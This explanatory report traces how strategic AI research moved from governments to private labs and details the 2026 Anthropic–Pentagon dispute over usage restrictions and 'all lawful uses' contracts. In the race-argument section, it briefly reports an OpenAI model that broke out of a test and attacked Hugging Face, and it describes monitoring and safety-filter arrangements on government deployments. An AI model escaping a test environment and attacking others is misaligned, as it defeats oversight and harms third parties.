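# Private AI labs, universities and the state in national security competition

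## How strategic research moved from governments to private labs

For much of the twentieth century, the state paid for the research that mattered most to national security and often owned the plants where the work took place. Now private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. "Private" here means not owned by the state, so it includes publicly traded companies. These companies draw on university research and university-trained staff, and they sell mainly to businesses and the public. Governments treat their systems as strategic assets. Officials buy them for armies and intelligence agencies, restrict their transfer to rival countries and, increasingly, ask to examine them before release.

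### Frontier labs and their models

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) highlights three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer; the online retailer Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and Zhipu AI, which has roots in Tsinghua University.

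A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights start out random. The lab feeds in text, cut into fragments called tokens, and the function predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The lab repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, and by Grogan's count its training took roughly 22 tokens per weight, or about 15 trillion tokens. A second stage of training uses human ratings and tasks with checkable answers to turn the model into a product that follows instructions.

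Whoever holds a model's finished weights can run it. Labs let other people use a model through hosted access or open weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can log or refuse requests, change the model or close an account. With open weights, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download and permanently gives up those powers. The leading American labs mostly sell hosted access, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published weights for many of their models.

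Governments care about these models because they are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. A model that reads software well enough to find flaws in it helps the owner to repair them and an intruder to exploit them. Military staffs can use the same product that drafts a company's delivery schedule to plan the movement of supplies, and intelligence agencies can use it to translate and sort more intercepted messages than their analysts could ever read. Uranium needs costly enrichment before it is any use in a bomb. A lab that improves its coding assistant for paying customers has, without any separate military project, also improved a tool for breaking into networks. Defence already dominates federal purchasing: according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI,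 the Pentagon accounted for 74% of the $810 million that US agencies spent on AI contracts in 2024. (The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

### The Manhattan Project, the Cold War and the internet era

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model of strategic research under state control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives its cost as $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with a first estimate of about $148 million. Congress funded the project without knowing what the money was for. The secretary of war discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 the congressional leadership in effect agreed to fund it without limit.

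The government owned the plants and laboratories, but companies and universities ran them under contract and did most of the work. According to the National Academies, the University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, and the chemical company Monsanto ran laboratories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, under a contract that divided control between the company and the government. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a short history of the firm's part in the Manhattan Project, describes the terms. DuPont was reluctant at first because its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely, and because critics had called the firm a merchant of death after the First World War. It accepted on condition that it made no profit, so the government paid its costs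 plus a fee of one dollar, took every patent and covered the company against losses. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of design, construction and operation, and the university scientists who had worked out the process had to accept a subordinate role. DuPont asked to leave when the war ended, and did so in 1946 although the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay. General Electric took over, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the project in 1947, continued to use private companies to run government-owned plants.

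During the Cold War, the government still paid for strategic research, but private companies now did much of it. In records going back to 1953 from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal statistical agency for research, federal funding for research and development (R&D) peaked as a share of the economy in 1964. That year it paid for 67% of all American R&D, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). Companies carried out 57% of the federally funded work ($44.6 billion of $78.4 billion, in 2017 dollars), according to data reproduced in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Government laboratories did a third, and universities less than a tenth.

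Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, worked under this system. It invented the transistor in 1947 for its parent's telephone business and developed the Nike anti-aircraft missiles for the Army. Aircraft makers also did both commercial and military work. Boeing built B-52 bombers to Air Force requirements. It paid for the prototype of its 707 airliner itself, then sold the Air Force a tanker based on the same prototype. The civilian space programme also relied on contractors. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* counts 36,500 contractor employees on the moon programme in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, compared with about 36,000 civil servants at NASA in 1966.

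Business overtook the federal government as the main source of American research money in 1980, and the gap widened through the internet era. By 2022 business paid for 75% of the total and the federal government for 18%. Federal research spending after inflation was still 1.8 times as high in 2023 as in 1964, but company spending had grown much faster. The change in who received federal money matters more for the state's hold on industry. In 2023 companies carried out only 19% of federally funded research, less than universities did, so far fewer corporate laboratories now depended on a government contract. The internet also moved from public to private funding. The Pentagon's research agency financed its forerunner from the late 1960s, and from the 1990s companies built a worldwide consumer business on it with their own and their investors' money.

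Even as strategic research moved to private labs, the federal government remained the largest funder of US basic research. In 2024 it provided 40% of the total and business provided 34%, according to NCSES's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026). Much of the federal money goes to universities, which train many of the people AI labs later hire.

### Who pays for frontier AI

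In 2025 investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies, 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. The count covers venture capital, private equity and similar financing for firms that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It includes more than frontier research, since nearly 2,000 American companies received first-time funding that year and most of them don't train frontier models. It also leaves out what established companies spend from their own revenue. Google's capital expenditure alone passed $150 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres. The largest investments still go to labs, such as the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round in March 2025.

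Federal research budgets are much smaller than private investment. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's annual account of computing research, lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2026 and estimates totaling about $4.2 billion for the year before. It describes this research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", and the budget is too small to replace them. Stanford HAI's total for all public AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 is $20.4 billion, about a fourteenth of private investment in 2025 alone.

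Comparing investment with research budgets exaggerates the gap somewhat, because investors' money also pays for sales staff, offices and data centres. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to NCSES. That is about twenty times the $3.1 billion of federal AI research counted for fiscal 2023 by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes that the White House totals omit classified programmes, which could narrow the gap, but only very large classified spending would change the ratio substantially. Federal agencies committed $194 billion to research and development across all fields in 2024, less than private investors put into American AI companies a year later.

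Private investment is a poorer guide to AI funding in China, where the state's share is larger than the 23-to-1 comparison implies. Chinese authorities invest through guidance funds, which are state-run funds meant to both earn a return and serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 Beijing also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. China has 85 AI supercomputers with full or partial state ownership, compared with 41 in North America. Even so, American private investment in 2025 alone exceeded the guidance funds' estimated 24-year total and China's 2025 private investment combined.

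The labs' most important backers are cloud computing companies. Grogan puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at around $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion, and notes that much of the money returns to the investors as payment for computing. Such a lab depends heavily on a private partner and hardly at all on the state.

Grogan goes further, arguing that the loop inflated the cost of training, so reaching the frontier never really required private billions. If so, a government or a university consortium could build its own model cheaply. The argument rests largely on DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which matched a leading OpenAI model at a reported training cost below $6 million. Grogan estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million to train. But the DeepSeek figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model, not staff, chips or earlier experiments.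 Private investment in American AI companies also rose 160% in 2025, which suggests that investors still thought scale mattered. Imitating last year's frontier models looks well within a government's budget, but building the next ones still seems to take the sums private companies spend.

### Five dimensions of the public-private boundary

The public-private boundary is the division between what a government decides and what a private body decides. A single label such as "public" or "private" does not capture it. The government owned Hanford but DuPont ran it, and the Air Force set the requirements for Boeing's bombers without owning any of the company. The table therefore compares the Manhattan Project, a Cold War aircraft maker and an American frontier lab as it stood in 2023 on five separate questions.

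| Dimension | Manhattan Project | Cold War aircraft maker | Frontier lab, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership:** who has title to the organisation, its plant and its product? | Government owns the plants, patents and bombs | Shareholders own the firm; the military owns the aircraft it buys | Founders, investors or a non-profit parent control the firm, and the firm owns the weights |
| **Funding:** who pays for the research? | Government | Government for military aircraft, the firm for most civil ones | Cloud companies, other investors and customers |
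| **Direction:** who chooses what to build, and how? | President and Army set the goal; contractors run the work | The military sets requirements; the firm designs to meet them | The lab |
| **Access:** who decides who may use the result? | Government | Government, including for sales of military aircraft abroad | The lab, for government customers too |
| **Information:** who knows how it works, and who may tell? | Government, which kept even Congress in the dark | Government for secret designs, the firm for the rest | The lab |

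Even the Manhattan Project has a private element in the direction row, because DuPont chose how to build and operate the reactors and could refuse the work. The aircraft maker is the mixed case, with some of its business public and the rest private. The government barely appears in the AI lab's column. Its clearest involvement in 2023 was President Biden's October order requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

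Part of the explanation is who the customers are. In its comparison of big research programmes, the Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the moon landing, so it could specify what it wanted and keep the results. AI labs sell to almost everyone, and Stanford HAI reports that 88% of the organisations in its survey data used AI in 2025. The Pentagon is therefore one buyer among very many, and it matters more for its prestige and legal powers than for its money.

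A lab that owns its weights and offers only hosted access controls who uses the model, so a government customer depends on the lab's continued consent. The Air Force did not depend on its contractors in this way because it held the bombers itself. Grogan sees open weights as the way for governments to avoid this dependence, because a state with its own copy can run the model without the developer's consent. Ownership also matters if the two sides disagree. When DuPont left in 1946, the government kept the reactors, the patents and the plutonium, whereas a lab that turned down a government contract in 2023 would have kept all of its technology.

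## What it means for a private lab to be an instrument of the state

A private body, such as an AI lab, is an instrument of the state if a government can direct its capacities towards the government's own ends, whether by contract, by command or by threatening something it needs. The government doesn't have to own the body or what it makes. Because the definition depends on what the government is able to do, a firm that has never received an order may be an instrument if it would have no real choice about obeying one. Working for the army every day may not make a firm an instrument if it could stop next month and stay in business.

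### Three tests

Three questions help check whether a real company fits the definition. Can the state direct the firm, meaning get it to do a particular thing it would not otherwise do? Can the firm refuse and still keep its main business? Does the firm's output serve the state's own ends, such as defence, intelligence or influence abroad? A firm is a full instrument of the state if the answers are yes, no and yes. Each answer is a matter of degree and can differ between parts of a company.

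An ordinary contractor does what its contract requires and can turn down the next one, so it becomes an instrument of the state only to the extent that it depends on the government's business. A regulated firm must obey rules, such as those requiring banks to hold reserves and drug companies to run trials, but these rules protect customers and the public rather than put the firm's capacities to work for the government. A national champion is a company that a government supports with subsidies, protection or diplomatic help because it wants the country to have a strong firm in that industry. The government can later threaten to withdraw this support, but until it does, the champion may use public money to pursue its own plans.

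### State actors in US constitutional law

American courts use a separate category, the state actor, for a private body whose conduct they treat as the government's own. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech binds governments, not companies, so someone silenced by a company can invoke it only by showing that the company is a state actor.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) gives the tests. New York City had chosen a private non-profit organisation to run the public-access channels on a cable network. Two producers made a film criticising the organisation, which later suspended them from its services, and they sued. Five of the nine justices held that the organisation was private and the First Amendment did not apply. They listed three situations in which a private body can count as a state actor:

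- It performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections.
- The government compels it to take a particular action.
- It acts jointly with the government.

Very few activities count as an exclusive public function. The US Supreme Court has held that supplying electricity, operating nursing homes and providing special education do not. A government licence, contract, monopoly or subsidy doesn't on its own make a company a state actor, and neither does heavy regulation. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck, thought New York City was responsible for a public forum and had delegated it to a private nonprofit, which therefore took on the city's constitutional duties.

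An older case shows how close the tie must be when the state has given no order. In *Brentwood Academy* (2001, reproduced on FindLaw), the Court held that Tennessee's nominally private school athletics association was a state actor. Public schools made up 84% of its members, their officials ran it, members of the state education board sat on its governing bodies, and its staff could join the state pension scheme. The Court called this "pervasive entwinement" and said that no single fact was necessary in every case. It added that selling services to public customers does not make the seller a public body.

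Under these tests, a frontier lab is a private actor. Training general-purpose models has never been exclusively a government function, and a Pentagon contract alone does not make a lab a state actor. The most likely exception is compulsion. If officials ordered a lab to cut off a customer, that customer might be able to sue as if the government had done it. But the Oklahoma Bar Association notes that persuasion is hard to distinguish from coercion when the government relies on conditional funding or informal pressure, and governments can use both on AI labs. A lab can therefore be an instrument of the state for years without a court calling it a state actor.

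*AI Systems as State Actors*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes extending the category of state actors to vendors whose AI systems directly influence government decisions. It argues that officials disclaim responsibility for software they don't understand, which leaves nobody accountable. The proposal would cover a company whose model helps decide who receives a welfare benefit, but it may not cover one whose model drafts an army's emails.

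The Constitution may also protect a lab from state direction. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, starts from *303 Creative*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of values, so Özden argues that demanding a version willing to carry out mass domestic surveillance means demanding that the company express different values. As the title suggests, Anthropic had not put this argument to a court. If the argument succeeded, the government could not force a lab to train a model, but it could still buy from another company.

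### Four companies under the tests

| Company | Can the state direct it? | Can it refuse at a bearable cost? | Does its output serve the state's ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company under a wiretap order | Yes, for the lines in the order | No, because a court can punish it | Yes |
| Arms maker | Yes, through the contract's requirements | Only if it has other business | Yes |
| Lab selling ordinary subscriptions to an army | No | Yes, while the army is a small customer | Partly |
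| Lab whose commercial success raises national influence | No | It has no order to refuse | Yes, as a by-product |

A telephone company under a wiretap order is completely an instrument of the state, but only for one narrow purpose. The order covers particular lines for a limited time, and the company runs the rest of its business as it pleases. American wiretap law requires the government to pay the company's reasonable expenses for complying, so nearly all the pressure comes from the penalty for refusing.

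An arms maker's ability to refuse government work depends on who else buys from it. DuPont could leave Hanford in 1946 because it had a large chemicals business. A company that builds fighter aircraft for one air force may legally decline the next order, but it would have little left to sell, and it would need its own government's permission to sell abroad.

The lab with army subscriptions is like a firm selling office software. An officer summarising reports gets the same product as an accountant, and the lab could drop the army without losing much revenue. The lab has more to lose if the government punishes a refusal by means outside the contract. In 2026 Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the government moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. An essay in Tech Policy Press, whose author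 filed a brief in the resulting lawsuit, calls the use of funding, contracts and licences to penalise disfavoured views "expressive governance". Another Tech Policy Press essay argues that public shareholders will make a costly refusal harder to sustain. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but outside shareholders got almost no control, according to its filing, so this pressure is probably weaker than the essay expects.

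The quarrel also hurt the government, because a state can't punish a supplier very hard when it badly wants the supplier's product. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials defending the supply-chain label in court while working to give more agencies access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

The last company in the table is the easiest to misjudge, because the state may have power over an exporter that it has not yet used. A company that serves the state's ends is its instrument only if the state also has some power to direct it. American films and soft drinks have spread American influence for a century, but that alone does not make the companies that sell them instruments of the state. Anthropic looked much like an ordinary exporter until June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export rules to make it withdraw its two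 most advanced models for several weeks.

### The race argument, premise by premise

Many people who expect private labs to become instruments of the state reason from competition between states. They argue that AI will decide national power, that states are racing each other to get it, and that no state can build it alone, so each state must steer the companies that can.

In *Locked Down*, the political analyst Anton Leicht gives a historical version of the first premise. States have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and he expects them to do the same with frontier AI. His evidence includes an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is good evidence that the technology is dangerous, but not that the country with the best model wins. Leicht also expects today's frontier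 abilities to reach freely available models on ordinary computers unless somebody intervenes. If rivals catch up that way, a lead will be short, and how well armies and companies use the technology may matter more than who had it first.

Leicht responds that a government that controls chips and software could stop the spread, using the most advanced AI to watch for imitators, and so the lead could last. But then AI decides national power only after some state has stopped its spread, so the premise becomes a forecast about policy as well as technology.

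*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that models the AI race as a mixture of a security dilemma and a patent race. In a security dilemma, each state arms for safety and thereby frightens the other. In a patent race, nobody knows how far off the invention is, but whoever gets there first gains a large advantage. Together they give each side a reason to hurry even when both fear a catastrophe.

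The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* objects that governments partly create the race by acting on it. If Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will read every link between an American lab and the government as containment, and both governments will pull their labs closer. As an alternative, the article cites Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, who suggested using the American lead to build an international system for safer AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. The rivalry is still real, but the objection means that neither government can cite it as a fixed condition unaffected by its own conduct.

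The third premise, that the state cannot build frontier AI alone, has the most evidence. Private funding far exceeds federal research budgets. According to Lawfare, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon now see more of what happens online than some government agencies do, and national security specialists have left for the private sector, partly for better working conditions. The White House also has trouble keeping its own experts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks had moved to an advisory council, that a second AI adviser planned to leave within weeks, and that the national cyber director was about to lose his head of policy.

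Still, the Manhattan Project also depended on private help, and the government kept the result. A state that lacks engineers needs private help, but not any particular kind. It can hire a contractor, buy a finished product or take a share of a company.

The conclusion that the state must steer is therefore the weakest step. Government offices run on commercial software without directing the companies that write it. Steering becomes necessary only when a lab's choices conflict with something the state badly wants. Leicht thinks such conflicts are certain because labs can offer only probable safety. They can say that few users will get round a model's safeguards, or that a rival would need time to copy it, but intelligence officials won't accept that. This explains persuasively why officials will want control, but whether they get it depends on bargaining power, and Leicht describes each side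 as dependent on the other. The government needs the labs for its strategic edge and for the stock market, and the labs will accept considerable control to stay in the race. Leicht calls the result close to a "public-private partnership in all but name". He accepts that governments will treat AI as a security matter, and proposes spreading the resulting power among civilian agencies, legislators and outside bodies so that the intelligence services don't hold all of it.

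### Security claims and chokepoints

The race argument starts from a claim about danger, and securitisation theory studies how such claims work. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional link between security and survival but extended it across five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue through speech. As E-International Relations summarises it, somebody presents the issue as a threat to the existence of something, such as a nation, and claims that it calls for immediate and extraordinary measures.

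*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, stresses that the speech fails unless an audience of legislators, the public or other interested groups accepts the claim and tolerates the measures. The paper argues that AI claims tend to succeed because the threat is abstract, so few people have experience that contradicts it, and because security agencies can classify the information that critics would need.

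Acceptance in the United States has been partial. The White House presented its June 2026 order on frontier models as voluntary, and the order did not invoke the legal authority needed to impose a licence. So AI has reached the top of the security agenda but is still handled through ordinary politics. The theory doesn't settle whether the threat is real, and a claim that suits an intelligence agency may still be true. It also doesn't predict well what governments do next. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the US, the EU and China, found similar alarm in all three but different responses, with the Chinese state taking the most comprehensive role. Heath's *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* shows governments also extending security policy to climate change, pandemics and the media, which increasingly strains trade and investment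 rules.

In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory of how states can use global networks as a means of control, which they called weaponised interdependence. Some of the networks that carry goods, money and information around the world depend on a few central points. A state with authority over such a point can watch what passes through it or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Hosted access fits this pattern well, since foreign users of a leading American model reach it through one company under American law.

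In June 2026 the legal scholar J. Benton Heath applied the idea inside the United States, in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. Heath argues that the second Trump administration governs by controlling who gets access to things people need, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules with little legislation. The June order is an example. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the order covers. The developer gives the government a covered model 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say when everyone else gets access. Heath compares the order with the administration's offer to universities of favoured access to federal funding in return for accepting new obligations.

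This is the order at its most ambitious, and the essay concedes that it may come to nothing. But it explains how a voluntary scheme can weaken a lab's ability to refuse. Without ordering anything, officials can make cooperation the route to early customers and official approval, so a lab that stays out loses ground to competitors that joined.

### Whether the labs use the state

Heath also argues that the labs use the state. The leading labs have spent billions of dollars on AI and want protection from competitors, and a scheme they help to design lets them "borrow the legitimacy of the state". This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. On the day of the June order, OpenAI published a nine-page policy paper, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluation of advanced systems.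 According to Fortune (2026), small and open-source labs worried that the review scheme would entrench closed models as "government-approved". A person familiar with a briefing on the scheme told the magazine that nobody had clearly defined which models count as state of the art or as a national security risk.

None of this proves a motive. A company that thinks its products are dangerous would also ask for mandatory tests, and large companies can usually afford compliance better than small ones, regardless of intent. An opinion piece in Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, accuses the labs of using alarm about their own models as marketing and says the tactic is now backfiring.

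The labs bring national security into their lobbying. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff classified briefings on their models' hacking abilities, and the discussion included alleged Chinese copying of American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks movement between government and business, says that both companies made national security a priority in their political work and also pushed for faster federal permits for data centres. Faster permits would save them money even without a race with China. The group puts Anthropic's federal lobbying at $3.53 million for the first half of 2026, excluding payments to outside firms, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump.

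OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired heavily from government. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI hired Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, and his new team will work on the company's policy and governance. In November it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, two months after he left the Pentagon. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites an American University professor who saw a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic has recruited several former Biden officials, including three from the National Security Council staff. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) reports that Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board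 in February.

Labs make these hires for several reasons. Some recruits work on security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs. Others have a background in safety. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) covers the appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led government testing of AI models, to the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. It also reports criticism that such appointments are a way to influence regulation. Former officials can bring the state's priorities into a company and argue the company's case to the state. OpenAI says that Driscoll will help its staff understand what national security institutions need, and will support the spread of "democratic AI" with American allies. Under the reasoning in *Brentwood*,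 hiring former officials doesn't make a lab a public body, because the officials who ran the Tennessee association were still in office.

In June the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market, which a lab that had captured its regulator would not expect. Federal policy may also have driven customers away from American labs. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports a complaint by Senate Democrats that unclear rules had encouraged American companies to use Chinese AI. Lobbying seems to have won the labs a hearing and a part in drafting the rules, but not safety from the government's power to punish. When a lab and the government want the same thing, it is hard to tell which is using the other, so the clearest evidence comes from disputes in which one of them has to give way.

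## Who sets the limits on military use of a lab's models

Anthropic and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 in a dispute over usage restrictions, which are a developer's terms on what customers, including governments, may do with its model. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Usage restrictions let the lab decide part of what the military can do with the software. Under an all-lawful-uses term, only the law and the military's own rules limit that use, and government lawyers are usually the first to interpret both.

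### From Project Maven to Claude Gov

Google faced the question first. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors and did not punish Google. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), a guide for lawyers who advise military suppliers, describes the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions of Project Maven. But Anthropic's objection came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than from staff as at Google, and the military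 already relied on Anthropic's product.

Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards of the same size.

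Anthropic limits what people do with Claude by training refusals and its written values into the model. On the commercial product, it runs software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had only a weak version of the monitoring software, which could not block anything and recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

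Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than a developer has with ordinary hosted access. Once a model was running on Pentagon or contractor systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider tested before anyone used it in operations. Lin concluded that the usage policy was purely a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court in Washington later disagreed, and much of the legal dispute depends on this point.

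### The break of February 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

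An incident that month made the talks harder. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no evidence of whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael did not name any step that anyone at the company had taken to stop it.

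Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide the service. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

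On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under that rule, a Navy shipbuilder that used Claude only to answer customers' emails would have had to drop it. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off access within days.

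Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department. The formal documents were narrower than Hegseth's post because they covered military procurement but not contractors' other business. Lawfare had already concluded that Trump's government-wide order had no apparent basis in statute.

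Officials kept dealing with the company. On 4 March, the day after the finding, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarises. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos. These dealings are strong evidence that officials did not really expect Anthropic to sabotage them. They are weaker evidence against the Pentagon's other worry, that Claude might decline a task at a bad moment, because an agency can accept that risk when searching for software flaws but not when directing an attack.

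### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the night Anthropic's deadline passed. Under the contract language OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept the models on cloud servers, where it could run its own safety filters, and arranged for security-cleared employees to take part. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that this "safety layer" was "safety theater".

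These protections differ from Anthropic's mainly in who can change them. The ban on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract depends on government rules, including the Pentagon's own, although OpenAI maintained that the contract locked in the rules in force at signing. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply regardless of what the rules allowed. The cloud arrangement may matter more in practice, because a developer that runs the servers can see how its filters are working and improve them. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov this way.

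xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems in February 2026, and press reports at the time mentioned no restrictions of its own. Google followed in April, with a classified agreement that reportedly covers any lawful government purpose. The reported text describes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as uses for which the models are not intended. It also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions and commits the company to adjusting its safety filters when the government asks. Google therefore has a written statement of purpose to cite if something goes wrong, but no clear power to act on it.

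The Pentagon got the term it wanted from three of the four labs it had funded in July 2025. Competition helped, because once OpenAI had agreed, Google or xAI would have lost the business by refusing, and the military would still have had a good model.

### The case for all lawful uses

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that authority over operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Amodei accepted this premise, writing on 26 February that the department makes military decisions and private companies do not. But officials' authority over the armed forces does not imply that a company must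 sell them whatever they ask for.

The next step in the argument is that existing law already rules out the abuses Anthropic feared. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, Anthropic's restrictions would have barely limited the Pentagon, and it is fair to ask why the department went to such lengths to remove them.

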